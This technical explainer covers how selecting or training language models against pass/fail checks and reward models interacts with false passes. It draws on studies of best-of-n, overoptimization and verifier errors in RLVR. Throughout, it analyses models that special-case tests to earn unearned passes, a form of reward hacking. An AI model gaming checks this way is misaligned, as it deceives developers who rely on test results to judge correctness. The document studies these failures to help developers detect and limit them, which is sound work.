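With the tests alone, the bad share stays at 10% however many programs the developer draws. If the developer also ranks programs by speed, drawing more of them can raise or lower that share.

### Selection among the passing outputs

Ranking moves the results away from the conditioned policy. This adds divergence to the gate's −log p, and the added amount grows with m, the number of passing programs compared. If no two programs run at the same speed, comparing 10 passing programs adds 1.4 nats to the gate's 4.6, and comparing 44 adds 2.8. The total reaches its maximum of 9.2 nats when the search always returns the fastest of the 100 passing programs.

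In this example, a graded score could make the selected programs worse by more than it could improve them, because 90% of the passing programs are already correct. Removing every special-casing program takes 0.11 nats of selection, while removing every correct one takes 2.30. Once a helpful ranking has removed the special-casing programs, further selection only chooses among correct ones.

Keeping the best of m passing outputs also weakens the guarantee on rare outputs, because it can raise the gate's limit from 1/p to as much as m/p. If the developer keeps the best of ten passing programs, the file-deleting program from the earlier example could make up as many as one in 1,000 outputs, instead of one in 10,000.

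### How much selection best-of-n applies

The extra divergence comes from best-of-n, applied here to passing outputs. For n draws, the upper bound given earlier is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

With a finely graded score, 1,000 draws apply 5.9 nats of selection and a million apply 12.8. About 270 draws are enough to match the test suite's maximum of 4.6 nats.

The formula's derivation replaces each output's score with its rank u, the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score lower. If no two outputs tie and each one is very improbable, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All n draws rank below u with probability u^n, so the highest rank has density n · u^(n − 1). An output at rank u therefore becomes n · u^(n − 1) times as probable. With ten draws, the highest-scoring outputs become ten times as probable, and an output in the middle of the ranking becomes about 1/51 as probable.

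The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the outputs that best-of-n returns:

KL = log n + (n − 1) · average of log u.

For the highest of n ranks, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the result to scores with ties. The proof uses the data processing inequality, which states that applying the same operation to samples from two distributions can't make the distributions easier to tell apart. Merging several ranks into one score is such an operation, so ties can't increase the divergence.

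Beirami and colleagues bound how far the true value can fall below the formula. If no output has a probability above δ and all scores differ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 1,000 draws from a model whose most likely output has a probability of one in a billion, the gap is at most 0.002 nats. If outputs tie and the developer breaks ties at random, the same bound holds with δ as the probability of the most common score. A pass/fail check has only two scores, so one of them has a probability of at least one half, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

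### The top score level sets the ceiling

As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns an output with the highest possible score. If several outputs share that score, they keep their relative proportions. The result approaches the base policy restricted to the top score level, so the selection ceiling is

−log of the base probability of the top score level.

The amount of selection best-of-n applies never exceeds −log s, where s is the base probability of the top score. Best-of-n raises the probability of higher scores by larger factors than lower ones, so the top score's probability grows by the largest factor, which is at most 1/s. For a pass/fail check, the top score is "pass", so the limit is −log p, as before.

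If a developer gives partial credit, such as a score equal to the fraction of tests passed, the top level is still the programs that pass every test, so the rule still gives a ceiling of 4.6 nats in the running example. Partial credit changes what the search returns before it reaches that ceiling. Suppose 90% of programs pass no tests, 9% pass half and 1% pass all.

| Draws | Chance of passing every test | KL with pass/fail | KL with partial credit |
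|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.13 nats | 0.90 nats |
| 100 | 63% | 2.27 nats | 3.14 nats |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 4.60 nats | 4.60 nats |

The chance of getting a fully passing program is the same under both scores. With ten draws, partial credit returns a program that passes half the tests 56% of the time, where pass/fail would usually return one that passes none. That is useful if a person can repair a half-working program. But nearly all the programs that fail the suite in the running example are bad, so the extra selection does little to raise the share of correct ones. (If the model can't write a program that passes everything, the top level becomes the highest fraction it can reach, and the ceiling changes with it.)

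A score measured to many decimal places may put only one output in its top level. If the model can write only finitely many outputs, selection still has a ceiling, but it can be far too high to matter. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences that a reward model would score highly. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under the language model Llama 2-chat. If that sequence alone made up the top level, the ceiling would be about 1,340 nats, and finding it by sampling would take about 10^582 draws. In practice, the number of draws sets the limit, and each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 nats.

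Developers can also use the rule to restore a ceiling on selection. If the score treats every passing program that runs in under a second as equally good, and one program in 500 meets that standard, selection can't exceed 6.2 nats however many programs they draw.

### Three ways to combine a gate with a score

In the speed example, the developer filters the programs with the tests and then ranks the ones that pass by speed. As long as at least one program passes, the developer never selects a failing program, however fast it is.

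Another way is to add a fixed bonus to the speed score of each program that passes. If the bonus is larger than the range of speed scores, every passing program beats every failing one, and the result is the same as filtering first. With a smaller bonus, a failing program can win. A program that exits immediately fails the tests but is faster than any program that does the work, so with enough draws such a program may score highest. If speed scores have no upper limit, no fixed bonus is certain to prevent this.

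The developer can also set a threshold and accept the first program that passes the tests and runs within a time limit. With a fixed limit, this is another pass/fail check, with its own pass rate and ceiling. If only the fastest tenth of passing programs qualify, the pass rate is 0.1% and the ceiling is 6.9 nats. In the harmful version of the example, every accepted program would special-case the tests. Finding one takes 1,000 draws on average. Collecting ten passing programs and keeping the fastest takes the same number on average but gives a bad share of 65%, so the threshold selects harder for the same number of draws.

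A threshold that keeps tightening has no such ceiling. If the developer lowers the time limit to match each new fastest passing program, then after n draws they hold the fastest passing program of the n, the same one they would have chosen by ranking them all at the end.

### When a higher score means a better output

Whether ranking helps depends on how often the highest-scoring outputs are correct. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyze this with the *ROC curve* ("receiver operating characteristic"), a standard tool for describing classifiers. Each threshold on a score gives a gate with a true-pass rate t and a false-pass rate f, and the curve plots t against f as the threshold moves. It runs from the bottom left, where the threshold rejects everything, to the top right, where it accepts everything.

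For one prompt, the accuracy of sampling against a threshold depends only on the model's base accuracy, t and f, as in the bad-share formula. Dorner and colleagues also write this accuracy as the average number of draws times the base accuracy times t. In the running example, that is 100 × 1% × 90% = 90%.

Very strict thresholds and very large n provably lead to the same accuracy. In both cases, the odds of a correct output equal the base odds multiplied by the slope of the curve at its bottom-left end. If the curve starts with a vertical section, so that the strictest thresholds accept some correct outputs and no bad ones, accuracy reaches 100%.

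The running example shows how much can depend on that corner. In the table, programs that fail the tests all tie for last place.

| Score | Start of the ROC curve | Accuracy of best-of-2 | Accuracy with unlimited draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | Slope of 891 | 1.89% | 90% |
| Tests, then speed, special-cased programs fastest | Flat | 1.89% | 0% |
| Tests, then speed, correct programs fastest | Vertical | 1.89% | 100% |

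The slope of 891 is t/f for the test suite, the factor by which one pass improves the odds. All three scores have an area under the ROC curve between 0.949 and 0.950. This area is the chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random bad one. Best-of-2 accuracy depends only on this area and the base accuracy, so the third column shows no difference.

This is an extreme case of another theorem in the paper. Even if a developer measures accuracy at every number of draws up to some limit, without further assumptions it could eventually fall to zero or rise to 100% beyond that limit. A developer who plans to keep the best of 10,000 outputs therefore has to check outputs that were each the best of 10,000, because results from the best of ten may not carry over.

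More draws never reduce accuracy if the ROC curve is *concave*, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. The curve is concave exactly when outputs with higher scores are always at least as likely to be correct as those with lower scores. With a concave curve, sampling against a threshold is also at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws. Best-of-n has the practical advantage that the developer can generate all the draws at once.

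A graded score can track quality over most of its range but fail at the very top. Suppose passing programs are scored by speed, and the fastest 0.1% special-case the tests, the next 90% are correct, and the slowest 9.9% are bad. The fastest of m passing programs is then bad if any of them is in the fastest 0.1%, or if all of them are in the slowest 9.9%.

| Passing programs compared | Bad share |
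|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Going from one passing program to three lowers the bad share from 10% to 0.4%, but with a thousand the share is much higher. A developer who stopped measuring at three might reasonably expect it to keep falling.

Dorner and colleagues tested their formulas with Qwen3 and Llama models that answered mathematics questions and rated the answers from 0 to 10. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of a few questions, estimated the ROC curves and closely predicted the accuracy of both methods. On one question from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, best-of-n accuracy was almost the same for different raters up to three draws and then diverged.

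The top-level rule also applied to their ratings. Even when they accepted only answers with the maximum rating, the search often ended after a few draws because many answers had that rating. To plot results for longer searches, they had to reject some top-rated answers at random, which used more draws without improving accuracy.

On the full question sets, Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers and two larger Qwen3 models rated them. The threshold method drew at most 25 answers per question. It was more accurate than best-of-n with few draws, but best-of-n caught up with more draws. On GSM8K, accuracy was the same with either rater when there were few draws, but differed between them as the number of draws grew.

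### Scores with rare, very large errors

Many goals come in degrees, unlike correctness, which has only two values. Kwa and colleagues treat the score as the sum of an output's true quality and an error. In their model, the effect of stronger selection on quality depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

If quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, quality rises, on average, by half as much as the score. An output scoring 10 units above average is most likely about 5 units better than average, with an error of about 5. The average quality of accepted outputs therefore keeps rising as the threshold rises.

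A *heavy-tailed* error is one whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. Extreme errors are then common enough that a very high score probably comes from an enormous error in scoring an output of ordinary quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the error's tail is also sufficiently heavier than the quality's, the average quality of accepted outputs returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

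For example, suppose 1% of programs pass, and each program's score is its speed score plus a bonus of 3 if it passes. Suppose also that speed scores have the same distribution for passing and failing programs.

| Distribution of the speed score | Passing share of the winners with unlimited draws |
|---|---|
| Normal, with a standard deviation of 1 | 100% |
| Exponential, with a mean of 1 | 17% |
| Heavy-tailed, falling as a power of the score | 1% |

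If scores are normally distributed, a bonus of 3 for passing gives an overwhelming advantage at the very top, because a score of 10 is far rarer than a score of 7. If they follow an exponential distribution, the bonus multiplies the chance of reaching any high score by e³, or about 20. If they follow a power law, a score of 1,000,003 is hardly rarer than one of 1,000,000, so the bonus makes almost no difference at the top and winners pass barely more often than random outputs.

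A limit on KL divergence doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the probability that an output scores above x is 1/x² (for x of at least 1). One output in a million then scores above 1,000, and such outputs average 2,000. If a policy returns one of them once in 1,000 draws and otherwise copies the base policy, its average score rises by about 2 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats. Returning outputs that score above a million, once in a million draws, gives a similar gain with a divergence of about 0.00001 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed score, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. A gate can't fail this way, because its score never exceeds 1. A divergence of 0.006 nats can raise the pass rate by at most about 5 percentage points.

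The evidence on real reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined one small and one medium-sized model. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret, but the other model's looked normal. A normal distribution has light tails, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors in the scores have light tails too. The theorems showing that quality rises also assume that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say is probably false in practice.

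### Overoptimization curves

The best-known measurements of this problem are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality would have required many human judgements, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They used its preferences to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected outputs with a proxy and scored them with the large model.

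As selection increased, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the results fitted the curve

gain = d · (α − β · d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence,

and α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. By this formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the best result came at 2.5 nats, or about 32 draws, then 60,000 draws would return outputs no better than a single draw.

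Mild, independent random errors can't explain the fall. If the errors are normally distributed, some outputs are selected because of lucky scores, but quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because strong selection finds outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after extra length stops helping. Larger proxies and those trained on more data were more robust. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the curves might not hold for more capable models.

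*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the curves on methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, and judged quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the results. A curve with log d in place of the second d, which Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, also fitted these methods. The best-of-n form fitted about equally well, so the data don't distinguish between the two.

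Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the amount of preference data affects the peak. In their theoretical model, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on KL divergence. A developer who raises K well beyond log M gains nothing more and risks overoptimization. Because best-of-n has a divergence of about log n, the useful number of draws can grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

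The experiment testing the dependence on M used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, much smaller proxies, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is much stronger evidence for quickly diminishing returns to data than for the exact formula. The judge was again a model, and a proxy can match a model's preferences closely while both differ from what people want.

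### What a ceiling costs

The limit on how much a pass/fail check can raise the probability of a bad output also applies to excellent ones. Suppose one program in a million uses a new algorithm far better than any the developer has seen. The test suite makes that program at most 100 times as probable, so it appears at most once in every 10,000 passing programs on average. The developer could draw it many times without noticing, because every passing program gets the same result. With a score that ranked it above the others, the developer could keep the highest-scoring program from several million draws and get it nearly every time.

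This is why projects that look for record-breaking solutions use graded feedback. Dorner and colleagues contrast Google DeepMind's AlphaCode, which filters its programs with test cases, and AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, which uses numerical feedback to refine solutions over repeated rounds.

The gains from ranking diminish as the number of draws grows. Mroueh shows that if the base policy's scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, a policy with KL divergence K from the base policy can raise the average score by at most √(2K) standard deviations. This limit is 1.7 standard deviations for ten draws, 3.4 for 1,000 and 5.1 for a million. It applies to the score, so it limits the actual benefit only if the score measures what the developer wants.

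A gate also gives little information when passes are rare. Each verdict carries an average of 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 1%, and 0.0015 bits at one in 10,000. At the lower rate, there is a 99% chance that 100 draws will all fail, and the developer then can't tell which attempts came close. A score based on 20 tests has 21 levels and can carry up to 4.4 bits per output. Even two failed programs will often differ in how many tests they pass, which helps the developer decide which one to build on.

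Partial credit is therefore attractive on hard tasks, where it gives this guidance without raising the maximum number of samples. It can still guide a developer towards the wrong programs. A program that special-cases 19 of the 20 tests scores higher than an honest attempt that handles most inputs but has a small bug that makes it fail half the tests.

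## Training a model on a pass/fail check

Rejection sampling leaves the model unchanged, so the developer in the running example needs another 100 draws on average for every new passing program. Training can instead build the selection into the model. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes outputs, an automatic check gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training updates the model's parameters to make the rewarded outputs more probable. The selection ceiling and the constant bad share still hold in an idealised version of this training, but both can fail in real training.

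### The best policy under a KL penalty

Many developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. With a penalty weight of β, training tries to find the policy q that maximises

pass rate of q − β · KL(q ‖ π).

Dymetman works out the solution for a pass/fail reward. The best policy multiplies the probability of every passing output by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The odds of passing therefore rise by a factor of e^(1/β). If μ is the new pass rate, taking logarithms gives

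1/β = logit μ − logit p, where logit x = log( x/(1 − x) ).

Training multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change. In the running example, special-casing programs remain 10% of the passing programs at every β.

| β | Pass rate | KL in nats | False passes among all outputs | Bad share of passing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0 | 0.1% | 10% |
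| 0.218 | 50% | 1.61 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.147 | 90% | 3.82 | 9% | 10% |
| 0.109 | 99% | 4.50 | 9.9% | 10% |
| 0.072 | 99.99% | 4.60 | 10% | 10% |

As β shrinks, the divergence approaches but never exceeds the selection ceiling of 4.6 nats. The fourth column matters to anyone who uses the trained model without rerunning the tests, because special-casing programs rise from one output in 1,000 before training to one in ten afterwards.

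The same β has very different effects on different base policies. Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90% pass rate requires a β of 0.23 if the base policy passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. The effect of β also varies between prompts, so the share of passing outputs that are bad stays constant only within a single prompt. In the earlier mix of easy and hard prompts, 2.9% of passing outputs are bad before training. A β of 0.25 raises this to 26%, because the pass rate on the hard prompts climbs from 1.1% to 38%, and 91% of the passes there are false. As β approaches zero, the share approaches 46%, the same as for resampling without a limit.

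### Retraining on passing outputs

A developer can also reach the conditioned policy without reinforcement learning, by collecting passing outputs and training the model to imitate them. Imitation training minimises the average of −log q(y) over these examples, where q(y) is the probability the trained model gives to output y. That average is lowest when q is the distribution the examples came from, which here is the conditioned policy. An exact fit therefore reaches the conditioned policy in one round, while the penalised objective only approaches it as β goes to zero.

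If the retrained model fits the passing examples exactly, repeating the process changes nothing, because every output passes and the new examples have the distribution the model already has. In practice, the fit is less exact. The model that Kim and colleagues trained to write "amazing" passed 41.6% of the time, so another round could have raised its pass rate, though it would have started from slightly distorted proportions.

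Extra rounds also help if the check makes random errors, because each round then multiplies an output's weight by its chance of passing. If the errors in the running example were random, 10% of the retrained model's programs would be bad after one round and about 0.01% after two, the same as if the developer had required every program to pass twice.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, asks what this kind of imitation optimises. He proves that it finds the policy with the largest gain in success rate, to a first approximation, within a fixed distance of the base policy. The distance is the *chi-squared divergence*,

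χ²(q ‖ π) = Σ π(y) · ( q(y)/π(y) − 1 )²,

and the data set the limit on it, so the developer has nothing to tune. Three quantities turn out to be equal: the relative gain in success rate, the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the old one, and the variance of the success probability across choices divided by the square of its mean. For a deterministic gate on whole outputs, each of them is (1 − p)/p. In the running example that is 99, since the pass rate rises from 1% to 100%, a gain of 99 times its starting value.

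A chi-squared limit also restricts rare outputs more tightly than a KL limit does. With chi-squared divergence capped at 99, a policy could write the one-in-a-million file-deleting program at most 1% of the time, compared with 38% under the matching KL limit of 4.6 nats and 0.01% with the gate itself.

Russo concludes from the equality that imitating successes is a cautious method. If done exactly, it never lowers the success rate, and when it fails to help, the policy barely changes, which the developer can see. In his example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the base policy picks each half the time. Imitating the successes picks the better option 50.5% of the time, so the success rate rises only from 50% to 50.005%. The guarantee covers only success as the check defines it, so if bad programs can pass, a higher pass rate may come from more bad programs passing.

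Russo warns that using a threshold to turn a graded score into a pass/fail check can cause training to lower the average score. Suppose a policy picks at random among 100 options with scores between 0 and 1. One option nearly always scores close to 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their scores are mostly very low or very high. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable option passes 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so imitating the passing attempts favours the reliable option. At a threshold of 0.99, the reliable option passes 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one 6%, so imitation favours the volatile options and the average score falls. A developer can avoid this by labelling each attempt a success with probability equal to its score, but training may then improve the policy much less.

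Russo shows that the first step of imitation training points in exactly the same direction as REINFORCE, the simplest method of reinforcement learning, which follows the gradient of the pass rate. Imitation then takes many more steps on the same fixed collection of samples, so it keeps moving toward the original policy conditioned on passing, whereas REINFORCE draws new samples after every step. If one passing output has gained more than its share of probability, it appears more often in REINFORCE's next batch and gains again.

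### Reward without a penalty

Some developers drop the KL penalty. All policies that always pass then score the same, as in the earlier comparison of four such policies, and the selection ceiling no longer holds. For example, a policy could always return one passing program that the base policy writes once in a trillion draws. Its KL divergence from the base policy would be 27.6 nats. The update rule determines which of these policies training reaches.

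A policy with only three outputs is enough to show this. Suppose 0.9% of the base policy's samples are a correct program, 0.1% are a bad program that passes the check, and the other 99% are a program that fails. Each output has a number called a logit, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results so they sum to 1.

The plain gradient of the pass rate raises the logit of each passing output by an amount proportional to

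q(y) · (1 − pass rate).

The correct program starts out nine times as common as the false pass, so its logit rises nine times as fast. The *natural gradient* measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change instead of how much the logits change. It raises both logits by the same amount, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at nine to one.

The next table shows both rules applied in very small steps. In the last two columns, the two programs' starting probabilities are swapped, so the false pass starts out more common.

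| Pass rate | Bad share, natural gradient | Bad share, plain gradient | Bad share, natural gradient, swapped | Bad share, plain gradient, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.2% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.4% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.1% | 90% | 99.9% |

The plain gradient improves a policy if its most common passing output is correct and worsens it if that output is bad. The effect depends on the probability of each individual output, not on the combined probability of all correct or all bad ones. Suppose the correct programs, which make up 0.9% of outputs, were 90 different texts with a probability of 0.01% each, while the false pass was still a single text at 0.1%. Correct programs together would be nine times as common as the false pass, but the false pass would be the most common single text. The bad share of passing outputs would then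 rise from 10% to 16% when half of all outputs passed, and to 32% at a pass rate of 99%. With unlimited training it would approach 100%.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used RLVR method, and find the same pattern. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each prompt, then makes those with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. In their model, whichever way of solving a problem is most common among the rewarded ones at the start eventually replaces the others. If a KL penalty keeps each update close to the previous policy, the update rule becomes the natural gradient and the proportions stay fixed.

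Neither rule describes a real language model exactly. A network doesn't store a separate logit for each whole text, so an update that makes one program more probable also changes the probabilities of many others.

### When the model can't match the conditioned policy

Even with a KL penalty, training can fail to reach the conditioned policy if the model can't represent it. That policy may require the model to coordinate choices far apart in a text, which is harder than writing one memorised passing text. Dymetman notes that for some simple checks, no standard language model can match the conditioned policy exactly.

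He demonstrates the effect with texts of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A text passes the check if its last symbol equals its first. Nine of the 27 possible texts pass, and the base policy produces a passing text about 35% of the time. In the model he trains, each symbol depends only on the one before it, so the last can't depend directly on the first. As he weakens the penalty, the trained model writes fewer different texts.

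| 1/β | What the trained model writes |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 19 different texts, with 000 making up 37% |
| 5 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%) and 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 000 (99.6%) |

About 49% of the conditioned policy's outputs would be among the six passing texts that aren't repetitions of one symbol. This kind of model can come much closer to the conditioned policy, but the version that imitates it best passes only 39% of the time, hardly more than the base policy. A developer using such a limited model has to choose between variety and a high pass rate.

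The model's limitations explain why the six texts disappear, but not why 111 and 222 do. A model of this kind could write 000, 111 and 222 in their original proportions and always pass. That policy is closer to the base policy than one that writes only 000, so it scores higher on the penalised objective at every β. The last stage of the collapse must therefore come from the training process. Another of Dymetman's experiments supports this, because the model had enough memory to represent the conditioned policy and still collapsed under a weak penalty. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the problem.

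Kruszewski and colleagues avoid the penalised objective and train towards the conditioned policy directly. For each passing output, they compare its probability under the conditioned policy, c(y), with its probability under the model in training, q(y), and base the reward on

( c(y) / q(y) )^(1 − α) − 1,

up to a maximum. To compute c(y) they need the base policy's pass rate on each prompt. If α is close to 1, all passing outputs get nearly the same reward, as in REINFORCE. If α is 0, the ratio counts in full, so passing outputs that the model has been neglecting get the largest rewards. Ordinary retraining on passing outputs is the version with α at 0 and every sample drawn from the base model.

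They tested this on Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They took about 10,000 solvable problems, held back 200 for testing, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, on the rest. Changing α traded success on a single attempt against the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeded. With intermediate values of α, the model solved more problems at least once in 256 attempts than with any other method they compared. The models trained this way also lay on the frontier between the two measures, where a gain on one means a loss on the other.

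Lean accepts almost no false proofs, so preserving the variety of passing outputs is safe there. When a test suite has false passes, preserving that variety also preserves bad programs. In the running example, a method that faithfully reproduces the conditioned policy would keep the special-casing programs at 10% of the passing ones, neither increasing nor reducing their share.

### When the bad share grows during training

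Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition under which the bad share rises in a model whose outputs share parameters. They assume a fixed check that passes every correct output, and training in very small steps along the exact gradient of the pass rate. Let G be the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of correct outputs as a group. Let H be the same for false passes and N for failing outputs. With q as the current bad share, it grows exactly when

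(H − G) · (G − N) + q · |H − G|² > 0.

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct outputs over failing ones also favour false passes over correct ones. It can also be negative, which reduces the growth of the bad share. The second term is never negative. It increases with q because false passes supply more of the reward as they become more common, so the bad share can grow faster as it rises.

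For the three-output policy, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so the bad share grows exactly when it is above one half, which matches the table. In a neural network, whether the bad share grows depends on what the outputs have in common. If one trick earns a false pass on every prompt, learning it on one prompt may make it more probable on the others.

Correct outputs can become more common even as the bad share grows. With the 90 correct texts and one false pass, the bad share rose to 32%, but correct programs also rose, from 0.9% of all outputs to about two thirds. Correct outputs become rarer only when the shift towards false passes outweighs the rise in the pass rate. Moya and colleagues observed both cases in small simulated problems. Correctness rose throughout when the starting bad share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was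 50%.

### Why the training logs can't show it

The developer can't detect the growth from the rewards. Suppose two developers run identical training with the same check and random numbers. In one case every passing output is correct, and in the other some are bad. The check returns the same results in both cases, so the rewards, samples, gradients and final models are also the same. Moya and colleagues conclude that an alarm based only on this record would go off equally often in both cases.

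A similar proof applies to prevention. No correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer false passes without also risking fewer correct outputs. Swapping the labels "correct" and "false pass" would leave the record unchanged, so the correction would be the same, but it would do the opposite of what the developer wanted. A KL penalty uses only the policy and the verdicts, so it can't give this guarantee either.

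These worst-case results assume that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond the verdicts. A programmer who finds a list of stored answers in a passing program knows more. Moya and colleagues formally represent this outside knowledge as *audits*, which reveal whether a particular passing output is correct. Their method changes each training update to make the audited false passes less probable, then removes any part of the change that would slow the rise in the pass rate. Because the pass rate counts only correct outputs and false passes, any probability the correction takes from one then goes to the other.

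In the language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint produced a false pass, meaning a wrong answer that passed the check. The model was first trained on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% false passes and 40% failing answers, and then with GRPO for 20 rounds.

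| Training | Answers correct on new prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| GRPO, with an audit of a quarter of passing answers | 95.2% |
| GRPO, with an audit of every passing answer | 97.2% |

With GRPO alone, 99.4% of answers passed the check, and nearly all of those passes were false. A developer watching only the reward would have thought the run had succeeded. But the experiment made false passes unusually easy to learn, because they were as common as correct answers in the starting mixture and one simple habit produced them on every prompt. The result shows that training can replace correct answers almost completely with false passes, but not how often this happens with ordinary test suites. The audits were also free of mistakes, and mistakes could weaken the correction.

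### Random errors average out in training

Rejection sampling checks each output once, while training checks similar outputs thousands of times. If the check's errors are random, a bad program that passes once will probably fail the next time the model writes it. Its average reward over many updates is then its chance of passing, so a check with random errors in effect gives training a graded score. In the running example, correct programs would earn 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.001.

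Rad and colleagues show that in their model of GRPO, the direction of training depends only on the sign of t − f, the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate. If the difference is positive, bad outputs gradually disappear. If it is zero, the reward gives no direction, and if it is negative, bad outputs take over. Errors that don't change the sign affect how fast the policy changes but not where it ends up.

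They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the verdicts from the full test suites as correct, then flipped some at random, independently for each attempt. The base model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| t − f | True-pass rate | False-pass rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
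| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The direction of the change fits the theory. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so it is unknown whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. Of the two runs with a difference of 0.3, the one with many false passes improved less, so the difference isn't the only thing that affects speed. The collapse in the last row is surprisingly large for a difference of only −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest that overlong answers, which their software scored as failures, may have made the effective difference more negative.

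### Systematic errors do not

A systematic false pass earns the full reward every time, so training can't distinguish it from a correct output, and the average error rates no longer determine the outcome. In the running example, t − f is 0.9 whether the errors are random or systematic, but at a β of 0.072 the best policy would write bad programs 0.04% of the time with random errors and 10% of the time with systematic ones.

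Published accuracy figures don't show whether a checker repeats the same errors, which limits what a developer can infer from them. The rule-based answer checkers in Gupta and Joshi's survey mostly erred by rejecting correct answers, and did so more often in general science than in mathematics. If those errors were random, correct answers would still pass much more often than wrong ones in both fields, and training would work, though more slowly in science. But a rule-based checker that rejects a correct answer because it is written as a decimal will do so every time. Training would then probably teach the model to write the fraction instead, which does little harm. Another checker in the survey accepted answers that were off by one. It would reward that mistake every time, which could matter more than its average accuracy suggests.

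*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) summarises two experiments that deliberately added errors to verdicts, and their results support the distinction between random and systematic errors. Plesner and colleagues flipped up to 15% of verdicts at random and found little damage. Egashira and colleagues added systematic false passes to arithmetic tasks. Training sometimes collapsed, and whether it did depended more on which errors they added than on how many.

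Zhang's own experiment used errors already present in a real test suite. The MBPP programming tasks have about three tests each, and MBPP+ adds about 105 more per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks with GRPO and no KL penalty. Half the runs took their reward from the original tests and half from the extra tests, with everything else the same. Zhang committed to the main analyses before collecting the data, which prevents choosing the most striking comparison afterwards.

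The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the models trained on them did almost as well on new tasks as the models trained on the stronger tests. Zhang scored both groups on the new tasks with the extra tests, and the models trained on the stronger tests led by 0.20 points. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points at 95% confidence, half the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable. Both groups improved on the base model.

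Some of the extra reward went to incorrect programs. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. In many of the other cases, the tests were at fault. In repeats with two other small models, 45.4% and 62.8% of such programs were confirmed wrong.

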